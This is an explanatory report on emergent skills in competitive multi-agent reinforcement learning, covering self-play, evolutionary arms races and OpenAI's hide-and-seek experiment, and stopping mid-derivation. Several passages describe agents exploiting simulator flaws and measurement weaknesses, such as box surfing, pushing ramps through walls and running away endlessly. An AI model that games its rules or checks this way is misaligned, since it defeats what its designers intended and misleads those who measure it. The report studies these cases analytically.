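# Emergent Skills in Competitive Multi-Agent Environments

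## What is an emergent skill, and how do agents learn by competing?

In research on competing artificial agents, an emergent skill is a useful, repeatable behaviour that an agent acquires without being directly rewarded for it or shown how to do it. Simulated hide-and-seek players, for instance, learned to wall themselves in with boxes, although they were rewarded for staying out of sight, not for building anything. Researchers have reported comparable cases in evolved virtual creatures, board games, video games, robots and, more recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots. The subject takes its vocabulary from machine learning and game theory, but its central idea, that rivals force one another to improve, is older and comes from evolutionary biology.

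### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses observes the nine squares and chooses where to place its mark. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn an observation into an action, such as "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise take any empty square." In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings change during training. The reward is a number that scores the consequences of the agent's actions, such as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

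Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to more reward become more likely. The noughts-and-crosses program begins by placing marks more or less at random. After a win, the training procedure makes the moves of that game slightly more probable, and after a loss slightly less. Nobody tells the program about forks, the positions in which a player threatens two lines at once. It comes to play them because forks win games. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want while leaving open how it should behave, and adds that a simple reward can produce a highly nontrivial strategy. ("Want" is a manner of speaking. The mathematics needs only a number to maximise.)

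That number is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over random outcomes. In noughts and crosses every reward except the last is zero, so the agent gets no direct reward for anything it does before the final move. Training still tends to reinforce any earlier behaviour that raises the odds of the final +1. Agents can therefore learn skills that are not directly rewarded, in solitary tasks as well as in contests.

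### Learning against an opponent

When an agent learns alone, its environment may be complicated or random, but it does not adjust to what the agent has learned. Adding a second learner changes this. Each agent's expected return then depends on all the agents' policies, as Ding explains. For two players, J(π) becomes J₁(π₁, π₂) for the first and J₂(π₁, π₂) for the second. The same π₁ may do well against one opponent and badly against another, so it makes little sense to call a policy the best without specifying the opponent.

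In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so J₂ = −J₁. Rock-paper-scissors played for a coin is an example. Two shops on the same street are not in a zero-sum game, because a busier street could raise both shops' profits.

A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a coin per round. Rock breaks even and scissors loses money, so the best response is to throw paper every time. But a player who always throws paper loses every round to an opponent who always throws scissors.

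A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players reach it by throwing each shape at random with probability one third. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) offers a loose gloss: Nash equilibria are "the best responses to the best responses". In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium pair π₁\*, π₂\* satisfies

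J₁(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ J₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ J₁(π₁\*, π₂)

for every alternative π₁ and π₂. The left-hand inequality means that the first player cannot do better by deviating, and the right-hand one that the second player cannot push the first player's return any lower. Note that an equilibrium policy is safe, which is not the same as being the most profitable. The one-third player never loses on average, but also wins nothing from the opponent who is too fond of rock.

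Self-play is training an agent against current or earlier copies of itself. The noughts-and-crosses program plays both sides and learns from both. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain that self-play is appealing because the learner always has an opponent of suitable strength, and because learning to exploit its own errors creates pressure to correct them. An early success was TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts.

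*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) analyses an idealised version of this process, in which each new policy is a full best response to the opponent's previous one. If the policies stop changing, each is a best response to the other, so the pair is by definition a Nash equilibrium. But they may never stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the policies cycle forever. Real training takes small steps rather than complete best responses, so this result does not apply to it directly, but cycling remains a concern.

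### Three meanings of "emergent"

"Emergent" has a troubled history in discussions of AI. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) collects several definitions of the term for language models. A common one counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Three-digit addition is a stock example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found that researchers in this field use the word either for sudden or surprising jumps like these or for capacities that nobody explicitly trained.

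They object to both uses. They argue that in complexity science, a claim of emergence requires at least a new, compressed description of a system that still predicts what it will do. Fluid dynamics is such a description because it needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and can ignore individual molecules. Success at a task is not enough on this view, because the claim also concerns what has formed inside the system. The objection seems fair. On the published evidence, most behaviours in the literature on competing agents would not qualify as emergent in this strict sense, though they would still need explaining. A wall of boxes shows what an agent does, but it is weak evidence of how the agent's network represents the world.

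In work on competing agents the word usually carries one or more of three weaker claims:

- **Not rewarded directly:** the reward contains no term for the behaviour.
- **New to the agent:** the agent could not do it earlier in training.
- **Unforeseen:** the designers did not expect it.

A skill can be new to an agent, unrewarded, or unforeseen by people without being all three. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go by self-play, with a reward for winning and no human games to copy. Leibo and colleagues recount that it rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that human experts know. The joseki were new to the program and unrewarded, but they would hardly have surprised anyone who knew Go. If the designers had rewarded the program for each joseki, the moves would still have been new to it, but they would have been both rewarded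 and expected. AlphaZero, a related program that also plays chess, gave up pieces for positional advantage in ways that surprised human players.

As defined at the outset, an "emergent skill" is repeatable, useful, and neither directly rewarded nor demonstrated. A skill is also described as unforeseen only where there is evidence for it. Such evidence is often weak, because people differ in what surprises them and researchers seldom write down beforehand what they expect their agents to do.

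A surprising behaviour can be welcome or unwelcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines "emergent" strategies as those that designers did not explicitly encode or anticipate. It distinguishes unfamiliar strategies that meet both the formal criterion and the intention behind it from those that score well by exploiting a constraint the designers left out or a weakness in the measurement. In this report, an exploit is a behaviour that wins through a flaw in the rules, the simulator or one opponent, and not through the kind of play the designers intended. A noughts-and-crosses program that won by crashing its opponent's software would have found an exploit and also acquired an emergent skill, since the behaviour is repeatable, useful to the agent and not specified in the reward. Some of the best-known examples are both exploits and emergent skills.

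### What a second player adds

Unrewarded skills can appear in solitary tasks, but competition can keep giving learners more to learn. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. In a solitary game on a grid of 19 by 19 points, a player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones and encloses the remaining 289 points. A learner who has discovered this solution has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones and territory block Black's expansion. The game is now Go, which has occupied human players for millennia.

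The board and the aim are almost unchanged, but the difficulty of Black's task now depends on how well White plays, and White can improve. Leibo and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. In an ordinary curriculum, a researcher has to design each task, and they see inventing enough good tasks as a bottleneck for the whole field, which they call the "problem problem". An autocurriculum would avoid this bottleneck, at least in part, because every improvement by one side gives the other a new task.

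The example shows that a rival can turn a trivial task into a very deep one without any addition to the reward. It does not show that learning alone is always shallow, since many solitary problems, such as proving a theorem, are hard. It also does not show that the depth will keep increasing, or that a given learning procedure will reach it. Leibo and colleagues call their paper a manifesto and present the autocurriculum as a hypothesis. They also warn that the sequence of challenges may repeat in a cycle.

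### Arms races in biology

The idea that adversaries drive one another's development came from the study of fossils and animals. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law". Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, explains that in most of the groups Van Valen examined, the chance of extinction did not depend on how long a species or lineage had existed. The number of survivors from an original N₀ therefore falls exponentially, as N(t) = N₀e^(−μt), where μ is a constant extinction rate, and half are gone after (ln 2)/μ. This is puzzling if adaptation makes species better at surviving, since older lineages have had longer to adapt.

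Van Valen's explanation was that each species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. When one species improves, life gets harder for its neighbours, and he used zero-sum game theory to describe the resulting fluctuation. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010), a close reading of the paper, notes that later biologists turned a claim about extinction into a broader one about fitness staying constant, and that Van Valen did not deny that species could improve over time. The constancy of extinction rates has become controversial. Solé reports good support for Red Queen dynamics over short periods, for example between water fleas and a bacterium that infects them, while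 in a rival account climate and geology matter more over long ones.

The phrase "arms race" owes much to Dawkins and Krebs's 1979 paper *Arms races between and within species*, which describes how particular pairs of adversaries, such as predators and prey, can drive each other's evolution. An adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on prey, which evolve a counter-adaptation that in turn changes the pressure on predators, and the result may be runaway escalation. A lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle, because prey that lose a chase die, while the predator only misses a meal. An arms race may end with one side driving the other extinct or reaching an optimum from which the other cannot dislodge it. Both sides may also settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or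 the race may cycle forever. Dawkins and Krebs said they were not suggesting that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

Escalation may not be necessary for new abilities to appear. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes coevolution in which the adversaries moved through a range of behaviours without escalating any one of them, yet increasingly intelligent strategies still evolved.

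The analogy with learning agents is imperfect, since natural selection works on populations over generations while reinforcement learning can adjust a single network in hours, but it is useful as a warning about measuring progress. An agent that trains against its current copy will win about half its decided games throughout training, whether it has improved enormously or only cycled through the same strategies. Progress therefore has to be measured another way, such as through matches against older versions, human players or unrelated programs.

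The evidence therefore has to show which behaviours appear, under which rewards, and how often they recur when the experiment is repeated. It also has to show why they appear, and in particular whether competition was necessary or a rich simulator and a great deal of computing would have produced the same skill without a rival. A third question is whether the skill is durable, because a behaviour that defeats one opponent in one simulated room may be useless against another opponent or in another room. The hardest question is whether anyone could have predicted the skill from the rules, the reward and early training.

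## What happened in the hide-and-seek experiment?

The best documented case of unrewarded skills arising from competition is a game of hide-and-seek. Seven researchers at the AI company OpenAI built a simulated playground with boxes and ramps, and trained one team of agents to hide and another to find them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six stages of strategy, from running and chasing to building forts, using ramps and riding on boxes, which surprised the researchers. They also tested which features of the training these stages depended on. Other groups have since rebuilt the game, providing some evidence of how often the same skills reappear.

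### The game and its reward

Each episode, or complete game, takes place in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent is round and can move along the floor, turn, grab and drag nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and only if nothing blocks its view.

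An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 of them, or 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. This preparation phase gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the room. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the hiders all stay out of sight for a fraction h of those steps, then, ignoring discounting, each hider's total for the episode is

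144h − 144(1 − h) = 144(2h − 1)

which runs from −144 to +144. Boxes and ramps do not appear in this formula. A hider that builds a fort gains from it only if the fort raises h. And because one visible hider costs the whole team, each hider has a reason to help conceal the others.

Agents also lose reward if they stray too far outside the play area. OpenAI says this rule is meant to keep their behaviour within a reasonable space, but it mattered more than that may suggest (see the section on simulator faults below).

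Both teams learned by self-play, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value function, a network that estimates the return an agent can expect from its present situation. In simplified form, the procedure computes

A = (return obtained) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimate for situation s. It makes an action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. An action that turns a hopeless position into a merely poor one therefore still gets reinforced, which helps when one team is losing most of its games. The value function in this experiment received full information about the arena, including objects and opponents that the agent itself could not see. The policy did not, and since only the policy chooses actions, the agents could not use this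 information to cheat at the game.

All the agents shared one set of network weights, but each acted on its own observations and memory. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate weights, the agents still went through all six stages but needed more episodes.

### Six stages

At first the agents moved crudely, and then the hiders learned to run and the seekers to chase. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls, close off doorways and lock everything in place, so that they were out of sight by the time the seekers could move. They often divided the work, with each hider fetching its own box.

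The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the shelter wall, climb it and jump in. The hiders responded only 10 million episodes later by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there. This apparently left the seekers without any useful tool.

Baker and colleagues had expected this ramp defence to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter, so the seekers could no longer surf.

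| Stage | Team that adapts | New behaviour | Episodes so far (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | Building forts from boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Climbing into forts with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking ramps out of reach | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Box surfing | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking every box first | 458 million |

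The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The figures for stage 4 differ more. The intervals between stages add up to about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues also report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours of training. The two numbers differ by a fifth and may come from different runs. Either is adequate as an order of magnitude, but the episode counts are not constants of the game.

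The gap between stages 4 and 5 lasted about 270 million episodes, more than twice as long as all the training before it. Someone who stopped the experiment at 300 million episodes would have reported four stages and a long plateau, with no obvious reason to expect more stages.

Reward is also a poor guide to when a new stage has begun. The hiders' average reward rises when they learn to build forts, falls when the seekers learn to use ramps, and rises again when the hiders learn to defend against ramps. But a rise could also mean that the seekers had become worse. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, how much of this movement happened during the preparation phase, and how many objects ended up locked. For instance, if ramps start to travel further while the seekers are still frozen, the hiders must be moving them. Even these measures are ambiguous,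 as OpenAI points out, because the distance an object has moved does not show its direction. Someone still has to watch the games to see what the agents are doing with the objects.

### Why a seeker could ride a box

When the hiders locked the ramps, seekers could no longer move them but could still climb them. The boxes were too tall to climb from the floor, so the locked ramps at the edge of the arena were the only way onto them. A seeker could bring a box alongside a ramp, climb onto the box, and then see over the walls of a shelter while travelling.

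In the real world, a person standing on a crate would have difficulty moving it forward by pulling on it. Their hands would pull the crate forward while their feet pushed it backward, and the two forces would cancel. Accelerating the person and the crate together requires an outside force, such as a push from a second person standing on the ground.

The simulated agents did not have this problem. Their movement action applied a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the body was touching the ground. The force did not come from legs or wheels pushing against anything, so there was no equal and opposite force on the box. Grabbing an object bound the agent to it. A seeker that grabbed the box beneath it and then pushed itself forward therefore took the box along. If F is the movement force, f the friction between box and floor, and m₁ and m₂ the masses of agent and box, the pair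 accelerates at roughly

a = (F − f)/(m₁ + m₂)

which is positive whenever the push exceeds the friction. On the ground the same simplification is harmless, because an agent that pushes itself along the floor looks much like one that walks. It becomes visible only when an agent grabs something it is standing on, and apparently none of the researchers had thought of that.

Box surfing is an exploit as well as an emergent skill, because it depends on a quirk of the simulator. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, treat it as exploiting a bug, since the designers had hoped for strategies that a human player might try. Quanta Magazine presents it as an inventive use of tools. Both descriptions seem right. Learning to combine a ramp, a box and a grab in the correct order was a real achievement, but part of what the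 seekers learned was a quirk of MuJoCo.

### Other faults in the simulator

In the first versions of the playground, the floor stretched out without limit. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it for ever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers responded by enclosing the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it. (Accounts differ on how common the trick was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, whereas OpenAI's captions, as the technology site Packt Hub reproduces them, describe endless running with a box as something that happened in rare cases when the penalty was absent.)

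Agents also exploited flaws in how the simulator handled ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that let it pass through the outer wall and out of the game, because of how the simulator handled contact. Removing a ramp this way was a more thorough defence than locking it. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Only the endless running seems to have led the designers to change the reward, by adding a penalty. This is a small exception to the claim that agents were rewarded for visibility alone. The penalty removed a strategy that made forts unnecessary, though it did not directly reward building them. The six stages came from a game that the designers had already fixed at least once after seeing how agents played it.

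### What the researchers had expected

OpenAI writes that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". According to interviews in Quanta Magazine, the team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. After ramp defence, they suspected that the experiment had run its course. Baker said of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen."

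Only the later part of the sequence seems likely to have been unforeseen. The researchers were interviewed after the experiment, when they could easily have misremembered expecting forts. But they had put movable boxes, ramps and a locking action into a game about visibility, so they had probably considered forts and ramp use. Their surprise at surfing is more credible because it is mildly embarrassing to have misjudged their own simulator.

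Baker and colleagues also guessed wrong about a variant of the game in which the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They expected the hiders to build one large fort around the food. The hiders instead learned to trap the seekers in a corner, which the researchers had not considered. The strategy makes sense in hindsight, since it presumably takes fewer boxes to wall in a few seekers than to wall in all the food.

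### What the stages depended on

None of this required a new training method. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here", and doubted that the result was surprising after learning systems had succeeded in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. His comment is fair with regard to the algorithm, and if the algorithm was ordinary, the stages must have depended a good deal on the environment and the scale of training.

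The number of stages depended on how much the games varied. In the full version, the size of the teams, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls all changed from one episode to the next, and all six stages appeared. As Baker and colleagues made the games more alike, fewer stages appeared. In the most restricted version they saw only two, so the hiders learned to build forts but the seekers never learned to get past them. One likely reason is that a varied set of games includes some in which an agent can easily stumble upon the next skill, such as a game where a ramp happens to stand beside a badly built shelter. With a single fixed layout, such a situation may never arise.

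Batch size also affected the results. A batch is the experience that the training procedure averages over before each update to the network, and Baker and colleagues measured it in chunks of ten steps. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 chunks did not reach ramp defence, while runs with 32,000 or more did. Above that threshold, larger batches greatly reduced training time but had little effect on the number of episodes required. OpenAI says the small-batch runs failed "in the allotted number of episodes", so it is unclear whether they would have succeeded with more training.

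Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 8,000 chunks to 32,000 halves it if the chunks are independent. This may be why there was a threshold. When seekers first touch ramps, very few of those contacts help them, and a noisy average can easily hide the small advantage of the ones that do. Enlarging the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters also helped, cutting the experience needed by a factor of 2.2, according to VentureBeat.

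Baker and colleagues also tried restricting the value function to what the agent itself could see, and the agents made poorer progress through the stages. A hider behind a wall, for example, can't see that a seeker is about to come round the corner. A value function with the same limited view won't predict the sudden drop in reward, so training may discourage the hider's most recent action, whether or not it was the mistake. With full information, the value function can account for the seeker before it comes into view.

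A rival and suitable rules were therefore not enough to get the teams past building forts. Two teams could play much the same game for the same reward and still stop at that stage because of choices about batches and layouts, which have nothing to do with the idea of an arms race.

### Do the same skills come back?

Later work has repeated the early stages several times. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for running reinforcement learning on very large clusters, used the original environment settings, network and PPO settings, and again found chasing, box locking, ramp use and ramp defence, in that order. Training reached ramp defence up to five times faster than in the original. It needed very large batches of 320,000 steps, which matches the threshold of 32,000 ten-step chunks. With the same computing resources, reaching ramp defence took almost twice as long in an arena twice the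 size. Yi Wu, one of the seven original researchers, worked on this project, so it is not a fully independent replication. It covers only these four stages, so it provides no evidence about how reliably surfing appears.

The first four stages, up to ramp defence, also appeared in a much smaller game. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a "quadrant" version, in which one corner of the arena is a room, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents could see everything.

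The best evidence on how often a skill appears, rather than whether it can, comes from *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022). Kanitscheider had also worked on the original study. The two researchers enlarged the quadrant arena from 6 to 9 metres and doubled the episode length from 80 to 160 steps. They expected the larger room to make discovery harder, because agents have to discover by accident that moving a certain object in a certain way brings an advantage, and such accidents are rarer in a larger space. They trained at least eight runs in each condition, each from a different random start.

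In every condition, agents soon learned to chase and to build forts. But when the objects started in random places, agents learned to use ramps in only 60% of runs and to defend against ramps in only 25%. Chance therefore affected which skills emerged, even with the same rules, reward and algorithm.

Kanitscheider and Edwards then added a teacher, a further learning agent that chose where the boxes and ramp would start. The teacher received no reward for anything the players did with a ramp. It earned its reward for finding situations in which the players still seemed to have something to learn, and the researchers compared three ways of measuring this. With value disagreement, they trained two value functions from different random starts and paid the teacher

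r = ½|V₁(s) − V₂(s)|

at each step. If both networks have learned what a situation is worth, they agree and the teacher earns nothing. Value prediction error is the gap between the predicted return and a target computed from what actually happened. Policy disagreement compares the player's choice of actions with that of a second network trained to imitate it.

| Choice of starting positions | Runs reaching ramp use | Runs reaching ramp defence |
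|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher, policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher, value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher, value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

Kanitscheider and Edwards suggest that the value-based measures did better because a new skill quickly changes the value of almost every situation, but changes the choice of action mainly at a few moments, such as when a seeker picks up the ramp. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few runs, and they apply only to this enlarged room, not to the original arena. Still, the difference between 25% and 100% is large, which suggests that any single run is a weak guide to what a game will usually produce.

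*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the experiment that replaced the untrained agents with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each game had one hider and one seeker, and the hider prepared the scene before the seeker took over. The model received only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side learned by reviewing its own play and writing down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). One seeker whose first leap fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again.

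Chi and colleagues warn that comparing these numbers with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of 2019 does not directly measure efficiency. The earlier agents began with random weights and had to learn how objects move, whereas GPT-6 Astra had already learned a good deal about walls and ramps and may even have been trained on accounts of the original experiment. The two skills emerged in the same order in both experiments, but the game nearly forces that order, since a seeker has little use for a ramp until a hider has blocked the door.

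### Curiosity without an opponent

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to build simply by exploring, with nobody to hide from. They trained agents by intrinsic motivation, rewarding them only for novelty. Their main method was count-based exploration, in which the agent counts its visits N(s) to each state s and receives a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. A typical bonus is 1/√N(s), which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth.

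The result depends heavily on what counts as a state. In one version, the state contained only the positions of the boxes on the floor, so the agent earned a bonus only for moving boxes to new places. In another, it contained everything that a hide-and-seek player receives. According to OpenAI, the curious agents moved objects around with no evident direction, and they interacted with them less meaningfully as the state grew more complex. This is probably because the number of possible states grows so quickly. If each coordinate has 10 possible values, one box has 100 possible positions and four boxes have 100 million possible arrangements. When the state also includes the agent's own position and speed, almost every moment is new whether or not the agent touches a box.

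OpenAI concludes that competition will be the more scalable way to produce "human-relevant skills" as environments grow. The comparison shows that seeking novelty was not enough to produce forts in this environment. It is weaker evidence that competition was necessary, because the hide-and-seek agents had a goal as well as rivals, and the curious agents had neither. A closer control would train hiders against seekers that never improve and see how many of the stages still appear. People watching the agents also helped judge which behaviour looked human-relevant, and they already knew what a hiding place looks like.

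### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues wanted a measure of skill that did not depend on the game, so they designed five new tasks. They continued training the hide-and-seek agents on each task and compared them with agents that had first trained with count-based exploration and agents that started from scratch. If building forts had taught the hide-and-seek agents something general about objects, they should have learned the new tasks faster.

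- **Object counting:** the agent, fixed in place, watches boxes slide left or right behind walls, and must then report how many went each way.
- **Lock and return:** the agent must find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock:** the agent must lock several boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get from room to room.
- **Blueprint construction:** the agent must move boxes onto marked sites.
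- **Shelter construction:** the agent must build a shelter around a fixed cylinder.

The hide-and-seek agents did better than both comparison groups on lock and return, sequential lock, and blueprint construction. They had no advantage on object counting or shelter construction. OpenAI describes the improvement in performance and learning time on the first three tasks as less than drastic.

The shelter result is odd because the hiders had become good at building shelters. OpenAI accepts that the agents could place objects precisely but could not use that skill in another context after a small amount of further training. It attributes this to entangled representations of skills in the network. In hide-and-seek, an agent only has to move a box when seekers are waiting and teammates are nearby, so training never separates "put this box there" from the rest of the situation. Baker and colleagues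 conjecture that the three successes came from reusing learned features, such as information about where objects are, and that success on the other two tasks would have required reusing the skills themselves, which is much harder.

Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents' knowledge was organised the way a human's is. In the same article, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them higher animals' ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. On these five tests, the agents look closer to being fitted to one niche. OpenAI expects agents to develop more general skills in environments that force them to use the same skill in many contexts.

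## Why does competition produce new skills?

The scoring rule in hide-and-seek stayed the same throughout training, but the behaviour that scored well kept changing. Ramps, for example, did not help seekers until the hiders had built forts. Competition can therefore produce new skills without a new reward, because each side's learning changes which behaviour earns the other side reward.

### Strategy and implementation

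Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent in such a game has to learn both which strategy to choose, given what the others are doing, and how to carry it out as a sequence of elementary actions. They call a learned way of carrying out a strategy an implementation policy. "Get over the wall" is a strategy for a seeker facing a fort. Its implementation involves finding a ramp, grabbing it, dragging it to the right place, letting go and climbing, all by way of small pushes and turns. In rock-paper-scissors implementation is trivial, because anyone can make a fist. (The distinction belongs to the observer. A hide-and-seek agent has one network that picks movements, with no separate part for strategy.)

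When one player changes strategy, the other player's options change in value. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, the first player starts with strategy A, and the second player has nothing to learn because all its options give the same payoff. When the first player switches to strategy B, those payoffs differ, so the second player can learn which option is best. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in a policy's value relative to other policies. A challenge can also be an opportunity, as when an animal reaches an uninhabited island and can feed in ways that would have failed on the crowded mainland.

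Competition can push a learning agent out of a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would do much better. An agent that learns by small steps tends to stay at a local optimum as long as its surroundings stay the same. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents in small, unchanging worlds end up repeating the same actions in the same situations, so they generate no new experience and stop learning. A rival can change this by finding a way to beat the settled policy. That policy then receives less reward, others become better by comparison, and ordinary learning moves the agent away from it.

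In most of reinforcement learning, exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration means trying others that might turn out better. Time spent on one is lost to the other. But in a contest, an agent that only exploits can still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the policy that looks best keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

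The idea explains why agents abandon old habits, but it is less able to explain where new ones come from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least occasionally, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour is less likely to occur by chance. A change in a rival's behaviour therefore helps an agent learn a new skill most when the new best policy is close to what the agent already does. For example, a seeker that can climb ramps and grab boxes is much closer to box surfing than one that can do neither.

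### Why evenly matched opponents teach most

Suppose a game pays +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an agent wins with probability p. Its average reward is 2p − 1. The square of the reward is always 1, so the variance of the outcome is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

If an agent wins with probability p and otherwise loses, the variance of its result, as a fraction of the maximum, is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when p = 0.5, 0.19 when p = 0.95, and about 0.04 when p = 0.99. An agent that nearly always wins or nearly always loses gets almost the same result whatever it does.

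The variance of the reward limits how fast the agent can learn. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, estimate the covariance between the reward and a term that measures the agent's choices. This covariance cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The reward's contribution to this upper limit is √(4p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's probability of winning. It is 1 for an even match and only about 0.2 for an agent that wins 99% of its games. High variance does not guarantee learning, however. Two players who toss a coin each win half the time but learn nothing, because their choices do not affect the result.

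Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that a program trained from scratch against a grandmaster would probably never win a game, and so would never receive a signal that one move was better than another. Self-play avoids this because the program plays against a copy of itself, which is an even match.

Recent work on language models has tested the rule on solitary problems with right and wrong answers. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If all of them succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of this for G attempts, each with success probability P, as

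P^G + (1 − P)^G

With eight attempts, that is less than 1% when P = 0.5 but 92% when P = 0.99. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the learning signal that is likewise proportional to p(1 − p). Measured gains follow roughly the same pattern. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), success rates rose by 0.16 to 0.18 at the next visit for problems that a model had solved one to six times in eight, but by only 0.05 and 0.02 for problems at the two extremes.

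The rule is useful but incomplete. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which recommends choosing problems by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, notes that the proof that this maximises improvement relies on a very simplified setting and strong assumptions. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) followed 2,048 mathematics problems through 20 passes of training and found that problems with similar initial success rates could have very different learning curves. When a model succeeds half the time, its results vary enough to learn from, but it may be unable to work out what caused the variation.

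### How a gradual process can look sudden

An example with invented numbers shows how a rival can switch learning on, and why the result may look abrupt. Suppose a seeker decides once per game whether to use the ramp, and does so with probability x. One adjustable parameter θ sets this probability through the logistic function, x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps x between 0 and 1. Let D be the average reward that using the ramp adds. The slope of the seeker's average reward J is then

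dJ/dθ = x(1 − x)D

Before the hiders learn to build forts, using the ramp doesn't change the seeker's chance of winning, so D = 0 and the seeker learns nothing about ramps, however many games it plays. Suppose that once the hiders build forts, using the ramp raises the seeker's chance of winning from 5% to 55%. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average reward rises from −0.9 to +0.1, so D = 1.

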